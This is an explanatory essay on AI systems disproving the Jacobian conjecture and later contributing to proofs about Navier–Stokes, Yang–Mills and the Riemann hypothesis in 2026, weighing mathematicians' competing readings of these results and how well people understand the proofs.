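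Yang asks what stronger condition would guarantee an inverse in every dimension. The condition applies to maps whose outputs each have the form rᵢxᵢ plus terms of degree two or more. It requires the determinant to equal the product of the numbers rᵢ whatever values they take. Yang proves that each output then depends only on its own variable and earlier ones, after the variables are reordered, so we can solve for the inputs one at a time. This answers the question completely, but the condition is so strong that only maps that are easy to invert satisfy it. *Global injectivity and real Jacobian conjecture in ℝⁿ* (2026) also looks for extra conditions, but for maps of real space whose determinant is never zero.

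### A closed question and a smaller open one

The volume of follow-up work doesn't prove Litt wrong. AI tools have made it much quicker to write a short paper or publish a repository of examples, and people have more reason to do both when a formula is famous. The reference list of *Collision-Generated Compression for Homogeneous Keller Maps* (2026) includes several repository notes and versioned online uploads alongside papers. One entry is a counterexample of degree three in twelve variables, compared with the 39 in Long's estimate. This is an improvement, but reducing everything to degree three was mainly a strategy for proving the conjecture, which is now known to be false in three or more dimensions.

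Litt's remark still seems right about the Jacobian conjecture itself. The disproof ended attempts to prove it in three or more dimensions, and no work so far has brought the two-dimensional case close to a solution. But he was too pessimistic about related problems. Long's Poisson counterexample started from Alpöge's map, van Dobben de Bruyn proved a general theorem to explain why it exists, and Gao and Gallagher have given mathematicians a supply of Keller maps without inverses to classify. None were known before the disproof. This is a modest line of research, and after four and a half months it is too early to know how far it will go.

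## Two readings of the result: narrow feat or rapid change

Litt doubted that much new mathematics would follow from the disproof, but it thrilled him. The Next Web reports that he called the result incredible and posted at two in the morning that he could not stop laughing. He also forecast that many more AI results would come soon. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, said the result had not changed his view of what AI can do.

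Both readings are compatible with the counterexample being correct. On the narrow reading, Fable succeeded because it had to find a short object that is easy to check, a task that suits a machine. On the rapid-change reading, the kind of task matters less than how quickly AI has moved from school contests to famous open problems.

### A job that suits a machine

Blumberg had more experience than most in testing these systems, having been on the team behind February's ten First Proof questions (Columbia News, *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?*, 2026). He told Mashable that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was the kind of thing he would expect AI to find, because he thought that checking the great many polynomials was hard for people but not for machines.

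He also thought the answer had little value. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes his remark that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". In another remark, which Smithsonian Magazine repeats, he imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured". People would want to learn something from such an answer, not just have it. Blumberg said Smale had listed the conjecture because he expected a solution to teach us more about how nature is structured.

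Blumberg contrasted the map with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, which mathematicians could analyze and build on. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Will Sawin of Princeton quickly used the same approach to find an even better arrangement of points. He, Thomas Bloom and their colleagues then used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

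The complaint about value became much weaker within days, when mathematicians traced Alpöge's map to the factoring of cubics. In Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, calls the episode "only a happy story" because people understand more than they did before. But these explanations of the map don't answer Blumberg's point about ability, because people and models produced them after the map was public.

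His point about ability is strongest when we consider the consequences of failure. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a counterexample each time it tries. In 3,000 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The failures waste only computing time, because calculating the determinant exposes each of them immediately. A model can therefore be wrong almost every time and still disprove a famous conjecture, though most mathematical work has no test this quick.

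In a talk that Physics World describes, the theoretical computer scientist Sanjeev Arora had said that AI does better than people because it is "basically tireless". Daniel Yamins, who studies artificial and biological neural networks at Stanford University, similarly suggested that, in the case of the Jacobian conjecture, people had lacked the patience for the search.

This is only partly convincing, because specialists had been very patient. Moh worked through the two-dimensional case up to degree 100, and others spent years on cubic maps. But two-to-one and three-to-one examples are impossible in two dimensions, and reducing a map to degree three turns a short counterexample into a long one with many more variables. People had no reason to spend the same effort on maps of degree seven in three variables. Even van den Essen had assumed such a map was too much to hope for. A model can try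 an unpromising idea in minutes, so it takes less to justify the attempt.

### Existing frameworks and plausible errors

An Indian Express explainer published on 3 August gave a more general form of the narrow reading. According to Vision IAS's *When machines do math* (2026), a summary for people studying for India's civil service exams, the explainer says AI speeds up research by exploring possibilities and generating proofs if someone supplies the right context and prompts, but may struggle to produce concepts that don't build on existing frameworks. SuperKalam's *When machines do math*, another summary for the same exams, more cautiously calls AI's ability to make conceptual leaps an open question.

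The point about frameworks fits the Jacobian result well. Alpöge's map uses polynomials, determinants and the roots of cubics, all centuries old, and nobody had to define anything new to state or check it. But most published mathematics also works within existing frameworks, so an AI limited to them could still do much of what mathematicians do.

The explainer's other point is that language models are "engines of probability" that produce likely text, which can be false. This is a good reason to distrust a model's unchecked arguments, but it has little bearing on the counterexample, because anyone can calculate the determinant. It matters much more for long proofs, where a plausible false step is hard to spot.

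*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, sorts AI's results in mathematics into two groups. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and the Jacobian map is the essay's main example. Others apply known techniques that experts working on the problem didn't know or hadn't thought to use. In the unit distance problem, most mathematicians expected an elegant known construction to be about the best possible, so they tried to prove it. The disproof used algebraic number theory. According to the essay, a specialist in that field who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but no such specialist had a reason to look.

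The two groups overlap, since the unit distance result is also a counterexample. It is not easy to check, however, because it consists of an infinite family of arrangements, and a reader has to follow a proof to see that they beat the old bound. Alpöge's map could equally go in the second group, because geometers already knew how cubics factor but had not thought to use this against the conjecture. The essay's more important claim is that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem, which is why Schneier on Security calls the results so far relatively low-hanging fruit.

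In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) was still making a version of this argument in October about newer results. He noted that people had given the AI systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Such history could have helped with the Jacobian conjecture too, since Campbell's and Orevkov's theorems had narrowed where to look.

### Counterexamples from before language models

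If finding counterexamples is a natural job for machines, earlier machines should have been good at it. Sometimes they were. Euler conjectured that for any n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a paper two sentences long that refuted this for fifth powers:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Lander and Parkin found the numbers by a direct search on a CDC 6600, the fastest computer of its day. There are about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers from 1 to 143 if we ignore order and allow repeats. A program can check every choice by adding the fifth powers and testing whether the total is a fifth power, so nobody has to know in advance where to look.

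Blumberg's remark about checking polynomials suggests this picture, but it doesn't fit the Jacobian conjecture, because there are too many maps for even a machine to check them all. Someone who already knew the degrees of Alpöge's three outputs and the range of their coefficients would still have about 10²⁸⁸ maps to try. A computer that had tested a billion billion maps every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

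People had found counterexamples in spaces this large before, by thinking of a structure that made most of the search unnecessary. According to Vision IAS, the Indian Express explainer mentions one such case, in which R. C. Bose, S. S. Shrikhande and E. T. Parker disproved a different conjecture of Euler's, about Latin squares. A Latin square of order n is an n-by-n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and every column. Two of them are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every possible pair of symbols exactly once. Euler believed no orthogonal pair exists for orders 6, 10, 14 and so on.

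Euler's conjecture holds for order 6 but fails for all the larger orders it covers. In 1959 Bose and Shrikhande built a pair of orthogonal Latin squares of order 22. There are more than 10²⁷⁶ Latin squares of that order, so they could not have tried them one by one. Instead, they arranged 22 objects into overlapping groups of four and seven so that any two objects shared exactly one group. This let them assemble the large squares from already known orthogonal pairs of orders 4 and 7.

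Pinchuk's map of 1994, which refuted the real version of the Jacobian problem, also came from a structure and not from a search. A map of the plane with outputs of degree 10 and 25 has 417 coefficients, more than the 239 for maps of the same degrees as Alpöge's. Pinchuk worked with three simpler polynomials:

t = xy − 1

h = t(xt + 1)

g = (xt + 1)²(t² + y)

He combined them into a map whose Jacobian determinant is

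t² + g² + (t + g(13 + 15h))².

A sum of squares of real numbers is zero only if every square is zero, so the determinant could be zero only where t and g are both 0. But if t is 0, then xy = 1 and g = y, which can't be 0. The determinant is therefore positive everywhere, which can be seen without expanding it. This method fails for complex numbers because their squares can cancel each other. Pinchuk's task was also easier in one way, because his determinant had to be nonzero but did not have to be constant.

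These cases suggest that when a search space is too large to enumerate, the hard part is choosing a small family of candidates that contains an answer. Van den Essen's derivation leaves six unknown numbers to solve for, which takes little work once someone has written down his family of maps. If Fable chose the family, it did the part that people did in the earlier cases. If Alpöge chose it, the model's share was closer to that of Lander and Parkin's computer. Bartosz Naskręcki, another mathematician, told reporters that the result did not come from a one-line prompt and that such a search takes real insight. He did not have access to the session either, so this was an informed guess.

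The essay on Schneier's site offers a guess between the two readings, that the model combined an intuition acquired in training with extensive computation. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, Alberto (2026) goes further, taking Tao's judgement that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the map as a sign that these discoveries involve some creativity. But Tao's judgement excludes only brute force. If the model tried one restricted family of maps after another, it would have been searching through ideas instead of formulas. That search would still depend on a quick test for failure, and this part of the narrow reading still holds after the comparison with earlier counterexamples.

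Ordinary mathematicians had begun to use models in this way by July. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez described asking ChatGPT for a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule) with special properties he needed for his research. ChatGPT constructed one. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he said the example would otherwise have been very difficult to find, even with a computer program. The example was one small part of a larger project.

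### The argument from speed

The rapid-change reading depends less on the Jacobian map than on the dates around it. Litt's assessments are a useful record because he follows AI closely and has been willing to call results uninteresting. In January 2026 he said in a podcast that the models of the time were at about the level of a contest problem, though one could probably get more out of them with some work. In May he called the unit distance disproof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found interesting in itself, according to QOSHE's *An AI solution to an 80‑year‑old problem has shocked mathematicians* (2026). Two months later, the Jacobian disproof had him laughing at his screen in the middle of the night.

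Others also measured AI results against their earlier expectations. According to The Next Web, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said that no AI had previously solved a problem outside his own field that was famous enough for him to have heard of it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said after the unit distance result that the prospect of it would have seemed laughable a month earlier. OpenAI benefits from such statements, but Gowers had no similar reason to exaggerate.

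The problems AI solved had become harder, judging by the effort experts needed rather than by how surprised anyone was. When AlphaEvolve improved on 23 known results in 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who ran it, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of them in a few months of work. By contrast, experts had spent whole careers on the Jacobian conjecture without settling it.

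Buzzard's reaction was the most cheerful. He told Roytburg that it was "a great time to be alive" and that the result showed the potential of language models to become the "supermathematician" that the AI researcher Christian Szegedy had predicted about five years earlier. But he was clear that the models had not yet reached that level.

Lee thought this case stood out for a different reason. In her Monash Lens article, she explained that earlier results, such as the unit distance disproof and Price's proof of Erdős problem 1196, were strong because the models had combined ideas from different areas of mathematics. The Jacobian counterexample is much simpler. She thought the difficulty lay in finding a good way through an enormous space of possible maps, and concluded that AI might be as valuable for discovering unexpected objects as for constructing proofs.

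Lee describes the task almost as Blumberg does but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Blumberg treats the search as the limit of what the result can show, while Lee adds it to a list that already included proofs. Her reading is stronger, because the other entries on that list were real. On 10 July, nine days before Alpöge's post, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. The conjecture is that any network of points and links without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut off part of the network) has a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. Alberto reports that the model was prompted to spend at least eight hours on the problem and returned a proof after one.

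No single example could have proved that conjecture, because it covers infinitely many networks. So the narrow reading may be right about what Fable did, but when Blumberg gave it, it was already out of date as a description of what AI could do in mathematics.

Alberto's list for July also includes disproofs of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which is about routing flows through networks, and of Maxwell's 1873 conjecture about the points where the forces from several electric charges balance. So three of the four July results he names are disproofs. Four results are too few to establish a pattern, but the proportion is about what one would expect if refuting statements were easier for models than proving them.

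The main weakness of the argument from speed is that people announce successes far more often than failures. When OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August, it estimated that the model's work on them would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for Sol. Noam Brown, who works there, said that the company had also tried other major problems but hadn't solved them "yet". Without knowing the number of failed attempts and their cost, nobody outside the company can calculate how often the model solves a problem of a given difficulty. The list of solved problems still shows that the best results improved quickly, but not how reliable the models had become.

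### Where both readings can be true

Litt held a version of each reading. He thought the disproof might lead to little further mathematics, but he expected many more results soon. Both can be true, because how much one theorem leads to is a separate question from how quickly new ones arrive. Gowers also called the result amazing while noting that a counterexample is not a grand theory.

Blumberg's position is also more compatible with rapid change than it sounds, because a result can reveal a lot about a trend without surprising an expert who follows it closely. He was not surprised in July 2026 that AI could disprove a conjecture from Smale's list. A year earlier, AI's best-known achievement in mathematics had been to solve five of six problems for school students. If his expectations rose enough in that year to make the Jacobian result unremarkable, he had already accepted a good deal of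 rapid change.

The two sides could also agree on what makes a solution valuable. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that mathematicians prize open problems partly because solving one is the easiest way to verify that work is new and interesting. With luck, the solution is a general technique that others can use rather than a highly specific trick. If models often solve problems with specific tricks, the number of solved problems could rise quickly while the supply of useful techniques grows slowly. In that case, both Blumberg's view of the value of such results and Litt's view of their number would have been right.

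The two readings differ mainly on how far success at one kind of task predicts success at others. Several mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress doubted that AI would be good at building theories, which means inventing definitions and frameworks for others to work in. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal there and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, questioned this doubt. He pointed out that people had said AI could talk but would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contest problems but would never do research. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thought that many mathematicians were commenting on AI's current abilities without considering where they were heading. But he also thought the evidence at the time was consistent both with AI levelling off before it could build new theories and with AI becoming able to build them.

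### Predictions that later results can test

Buzzard gave the clearest test in July, when he said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. A proof of that length has hundreds of steps, and great proofs can be longer still. Language models tend to fill gaps in an argument with text that sounds right, and they lack a human author's incentive to avoid this, which is the risk of losing colleagues' trust.

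The longer a proof is, the more likely a model is to make an error that ruins it. If a proof has 300 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole proof is correct only about 5% of the time. In the earlier example of a search for a counterexample, a model that failed on 99.9% of its attempts still had a 95% chance of succeeding in the end, because it needed only one success. This difference is the best reason to think that the Jacobian disproof is weak evidence about whether models can produce proofs of the kind Buzzard described.

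By the same arithmetic, the limit could disappear quickly. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 300 are correct rises from 5% to 74%. A proof assistant such as Lean would help even more, since it rejects a bad step immediately and lets the model try again. Searching for a long proof would then be more like searching for a counterexample, because each step could be tested quickly. Roytburg makes a similar point about Buzzard, who works mainly on Lean and may therefore help remove the obstacle he describes. But this calculation simplifies real proofs. If the overall plan is wrong, a step can be impossible however many times the model tries it, and translating a new area of mathematics into Lean is a large job.

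The narrow reading also implies a prediction about the kinds of problem AI will solve. If its success in July came mainly from quick checking, later successes should be concentrated on problems with short answers that are easy to verify, while long arguments and new theories lag well behind. If the rapid-change reading is right, the gap should close within months or a few years. Other predictions from July and August bear on this:

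| Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many more results will come soon | Litt | Several months without a major one |
| AI will fill in technical details while people supply new theories and ideas | Yu Deng, Fields medallist | A model supplying the central idea of a new theory |
| AI will build new theories, probably "sooner rather than later" | Schneier on Security | Years of solved problems without a new framework that mathematicians adopt |
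| AI will very shortly be better than mathematicians at research | Tsimerman | Experts continuing for years to solve problems that models can't |
| A major result will soon have a proof that no human can understand and explain | Tao | People explaining each major AI result soon after it appears |

Litt's prediction was the quickest to test, and Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge alone had a part in two more major results by late August. Buzzard was describing July, not making a forecast, so a long proof by a model in a later month would show how long the limit lasted but would not make him wrong.

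Deng's prediction is harder to test because he added that mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI gets stronger. If they do that after each success, no result could count against him. Jordan Ellenberg described the same habit approvingly in 2014, writing that mathematicians would reclassify as computation whatever machines learned to do. A fair test has to use "technical detail" as people used it in July 2026. Choosing the family of maps that led to the Jacobian counterexample would not have counted as a technical detail then.

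"Soon" and "shortly" can also be read in different ways. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia who objected to Tsimerman's warnings, took him to mean that there would be no human mathematicians in four years, that is, by 2030. Alberto was more exact about one problem, writing in August of a later version of OpenAI's Astra model solving the Riemann hypothesis "next year". Alpöge solved it with Claude even sooner, by November, according to Kanjilal (2026) in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

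## AI results since July 2026 and how well people understand them

Litt's forecast that many more AI results would come soon proved right within two weeks. Between August and November, AI systems had a part in solving two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and half of another. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem, and mathematicians had solved only one since it published the list in 2000. Most of the new results are long proofs, so they are a better test than the Jacobian map of the July arguments about what models can do, but they are also much harder to understand.

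### August: ten open problems and the zeros of the zeta function

The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August came from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI described several of the problems as "of broad interest across mathematics as a whole", according to Understanding AI. Business Standard's *The AI maths crisis* (2026) reports that the proofs were very difficult for people to follow because they were in Lean instead of ordinary mathematical prose.

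noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, reports that the ten main files contain no placeholders for missing steps and assume only Lean's three standard axioms. People still have to confirm that each formal statement expresses the conjecture named in the title, since a mistake there produces a true theorem about something else. Ten research problems need readers who know each subject.

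Later that month, Anthropic published a result about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. For an input s greater than 1, the function's value is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying together the factors 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), one for each prime p, gives the same value. Mathematicians extend the function to complex inputs and ask where it is zero. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every zero lies on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

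People had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly encouragement, told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's arguments.

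The proof combines earlier work by Enrico Bombieri and several others. It builds an algebraic expression in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. It then uses an inequality to show that there must be many independent parts. In a simple example of this type of inequality, if a list of numbers adds up to 100 and their squares add up to 125, at least 100²/125 = 80 of the numbers must be nonzero. This follows from the two totals alone, without finding which numbers are nonzero.

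This result concerns infinitely many zeros, so no single example could have proved it. In the paper, which is about 34 pages long, Claude takes credit for the argument and its verification, and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both of Anthropic, studied the result and wrote a shorter account for experts. Two outside specialists examined the paper, and Claude wrote a Lean proof with another Anthropic employee. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have provided one. He saw no way to get from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis.

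### September: a fluid whose speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. A single example of a blow-up would refute the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth. *Finite-time blowup*, a September post on the blog Quomodocumque, recalls many specialists saying that blow-up was the more likely answer.

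On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had proved that a blow-up can happen. The written proof is 166 pages long, and Business Standard reports that 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to produce and verify the result. OpenAI also released a Lean proof.

Like the Jacobian disproof, this result is a counterexample, but nobody can write down the flow in 216 characters and substitute three points, as they could with Alpöge's map. A reader needs a proof that the flow exists, obeys the equations, stays smooth until the critical moment, and then stops being smooth. On the narrow reading, counterexamples are easy to check, which was true of Alpöge's map but isn't true in general.

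The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the 166-page written proof is sound. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two arguments do not correspond, so a reader can't rely on the Lean check when using the written proof to understand why the theorem is true.

OpenAI's models could draw on a great deal of human work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the speed of the result remarkable, but pointed to decades of progress by mathematicians and to recent work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Just before OpenAI's announcement, the two published a blow-up result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, in the case where a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. They had used AI heavily in that work.

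Buckmaster explained the main idea to Tao by phone, and Tao (2026) posted it on Mastodon. The construction, which builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, fine ripple in one place. The large flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the large flow. At the right time, the ripple becomes dominant and amplifies an even finer ripple. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. For example, if each round takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within twice the time the first one takes.

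In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster did the same for Navier–Stokes. They used AI heavily in both proofs, and both have Lean versions.

### October: hundreds of results and a quantum theory

In October OpenAI released several hundred more results. Torres puts the number at 377 and says most came from a single prompt, while Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, counts 372 results in 719 PDF files. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, or at least to say which steps are new and which are known. She found that OpenAI had not done this and that some of the work contained errors serious enough for a retraction. A month later, Buzzard noted that many of the formal proofs had still not gone through the full set of checks. The release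 is strong evidence of speed, but we can infer little from its size about how much of it mathematicians can use.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To make predictions from such a theory, physicists average over the infinitely many possible configurations of a field. Nobody had shown that this average makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). A standard approach replaces space and time with a grid of points, where the average is an ordinary integral. The hard part is proving that the results converge as the grid becomes finer.

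OpenAI's proof shows that the theory without matter particles is well defined. The prize problem also requires a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November.

This is a claim that something exists, as with a counterexample, but the object is an entire physical theory, and nearly all of the work is proving that it has the required properties.

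### November: the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis implies that the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is too high by 3,104. The square root of ten billion is 100,000.

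Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Kanjilal reports that in October Tao did not expect a solution before 2050.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about curves. His method uses repeated roots of a polynomial to get a good upper bound on the number of points in a set. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated ones, so if it has a root repeated five times at every point of the set, the set contains at most 20 points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root, which had kept people from using the method on the original hypothesis.

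Alpöge says he found the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He says the model's most surprising suggestion was to imitate repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length is about the square root of the range of numbers under study, so a range of a million requires about a thousand lifts.

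*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide made by readers of the proof, divides the argument into three steps:

1. On certain long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, some weighted counts of primes never exceed their expected values by much more than a square root.
2. Any zero to the right of the line would eventually make these counts exceed that limit, so there are no such zeros.
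3. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Almost all of the difficulty is in the first step, which uses the chain of theta lifts. The other two steps use well-understood methods, and the guide's makers checked them separately in Lean, assuming the first step.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Maier also points out that the "generalized" hypothesis it proves covers only one family of functions, Dirichlet's, though mathematicians often use the name for a hypothesis that covers others too.

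Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already done the work for the first question. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, they added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the statement did not come from Alpöge or the model.

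*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check, run on the University of Waterloo's computers, that addressed the other three. Every file compiled, and the theorems depended only on the standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file in a second run, and a separately written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems use. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

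On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a second proof, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, and it had no Lean version. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Alpöge's share of the credit for the Riemann proof is debatable. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The August result on the zeta function makes this less certain, because the model found a new idea with little more than encouragement, but that result was a much smaller step. The evidence from November suggests that a person chose the direction and the model supplied both technical work and some of the central ideas.

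That counts against Deng's July prediction that people would supply the new ideas and AI would fill in technical details. Choosing the chain of theta lifts would not have been a technical detail by July's standards.

### The 150-page limit

Buzzard was right when he said in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. One could object that Lean had verified a different argument from the one on those pages, so they did not show that a model could write a long proof that readers can trust. By 20 November this objection no longer supported Buzzard's claim, because Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu had a readable proof for the Euler equations with a Lean version, and the Riemann proof was far longer than anything Buzzard had described.

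His argument for the limit was that errors build up over many steps. The Riemann proof has 819,000 theorems and lemmas, so even a tiny error rate would have ruined it if the mistakes had gone uncaught, but Lean could reject each faulty step.

The narrow reading was partly right. It implied that long arguments would lag well behind short answers that are easy to check, but that gap closed in four months. It also explained the July success by how quickly a model can detect failure, and this explanation also fits the November success. Lean made it possible to test long proofs quickly, as the determinant had for the Jacobian map. Neither success shows how well a model would do where no such test exists, for example in deciding which definitions are worth making.

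### A counterexample that Tao could only partly explain

In late November, attention turned from whether the results were true to whether anyone understood them. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) described many AI-powered proofs as too big for people to digest. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) reported that one such proof was not yet fully understood even by its author.

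When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He also wrote that he had little command of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, one of the main theories the proof uses. Two days later, Maier concluded that nobody could explain the proof from end to end.

An earlier and smaller case shows that length is not the only obstacle. On 6 August Tao published *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* on his blog, What's new. The HRT conjecture, named after Christopher Heil, Jayakumar Ramanathan and Pankaj Topiwala, is about functions of one variable, such as the signal from a microphone. We can shift a signal in time by moving it earlier or later, and in frequency by multiplying it by a pure wave. The conjecture is that if a nonzero signal dies away suitably in both directions, no finite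 combination of different shifted copies can cancel out completely.

The condition about dying away is essential. A sine wave, which never dies away, cancels with a copy of itself shifted by half a cycle, since sin(x + π) + sin x = 0.

A simple case shows why the conjecture was plausible. Suppose that g(x + 1) = P(x)g(x), where P is a sum of a few pure waves. Each term on the right is a frequency shift of g, so the conjecture rules out this relation. A counterexample of this form would have to shrink in both directions. Moving n steps to the right multiplies g by n values of P, and moving n steps to the left divides it by n values of P. Since P behaves much the same on average in both directions, a function that shrinks on one side will usually grow on the other.

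Checking a counterexample to this conjecture also takes more than substituting a few numbers, because the copies must cancel at every point of an infinite line. An explanation should show how the copies can cancel exactly and still decay in both directions.

By putting "partial" in his title, Tao acknowledged that he had not found reasons for everything in the HRT counterexample. He had called his posts on the unit distance and Jacobian results simply digestions, as TagTeam's index of his blog shows, even though the Jacobian post left what he called a miracle unexplained. By his own standard, then, he explained less of the HRT counterexample than of Alpöge's map.

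### Knowing, following and having the idea

A person can know that a theorem is true without being able to follow its proof, or follow every step of the proof without seeing why it works. For example, people could follow the calculation of Alpöge's determinant without seeing why it worked. The idea behind it came later, from the factoring of cubics, and people could then use it to rebuild the map for themselves.

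Mathematicians can also have the idea behind a proof without having all the steps. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that William Thurston had a major insight about three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs, and that two critics thought this could hold up other people's work. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use. The two usually came together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas behind it, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

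*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, November 2026) ranks that month's three results by how well people understood them. The Euler proof comes first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper, ranked second, is "technically human-readable" but needs rewriting, although its strategy is clear. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis comes last because it existed only in Lean.

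Every result in this table is known to be true:

| Result | Can people follow each step? | Do people have the idea? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes, from the first day | Yes, within days |
| Claude's bound on zeta zeros | Yes, specialists can | Yes, a short note for experts sets it out |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force | With difficulty, until someone rewrites the paper | Yes, in outline |
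| Riemann hypothesis | No, as of late November | Only in broad outline |

The HRT counterexample belongs between the first and last rows, since Tao could explain part of it. The Yang–Mills proof is harder to place, because the computer check shows that it is correct but not how well people understand it.

In July, Tao predicted that a major result would soon have a proof that no human could understand and explain. The Riemann proof fits this description better than the other results do, at least for its first weeks. Kanjilal quotes Tao as saying of it, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

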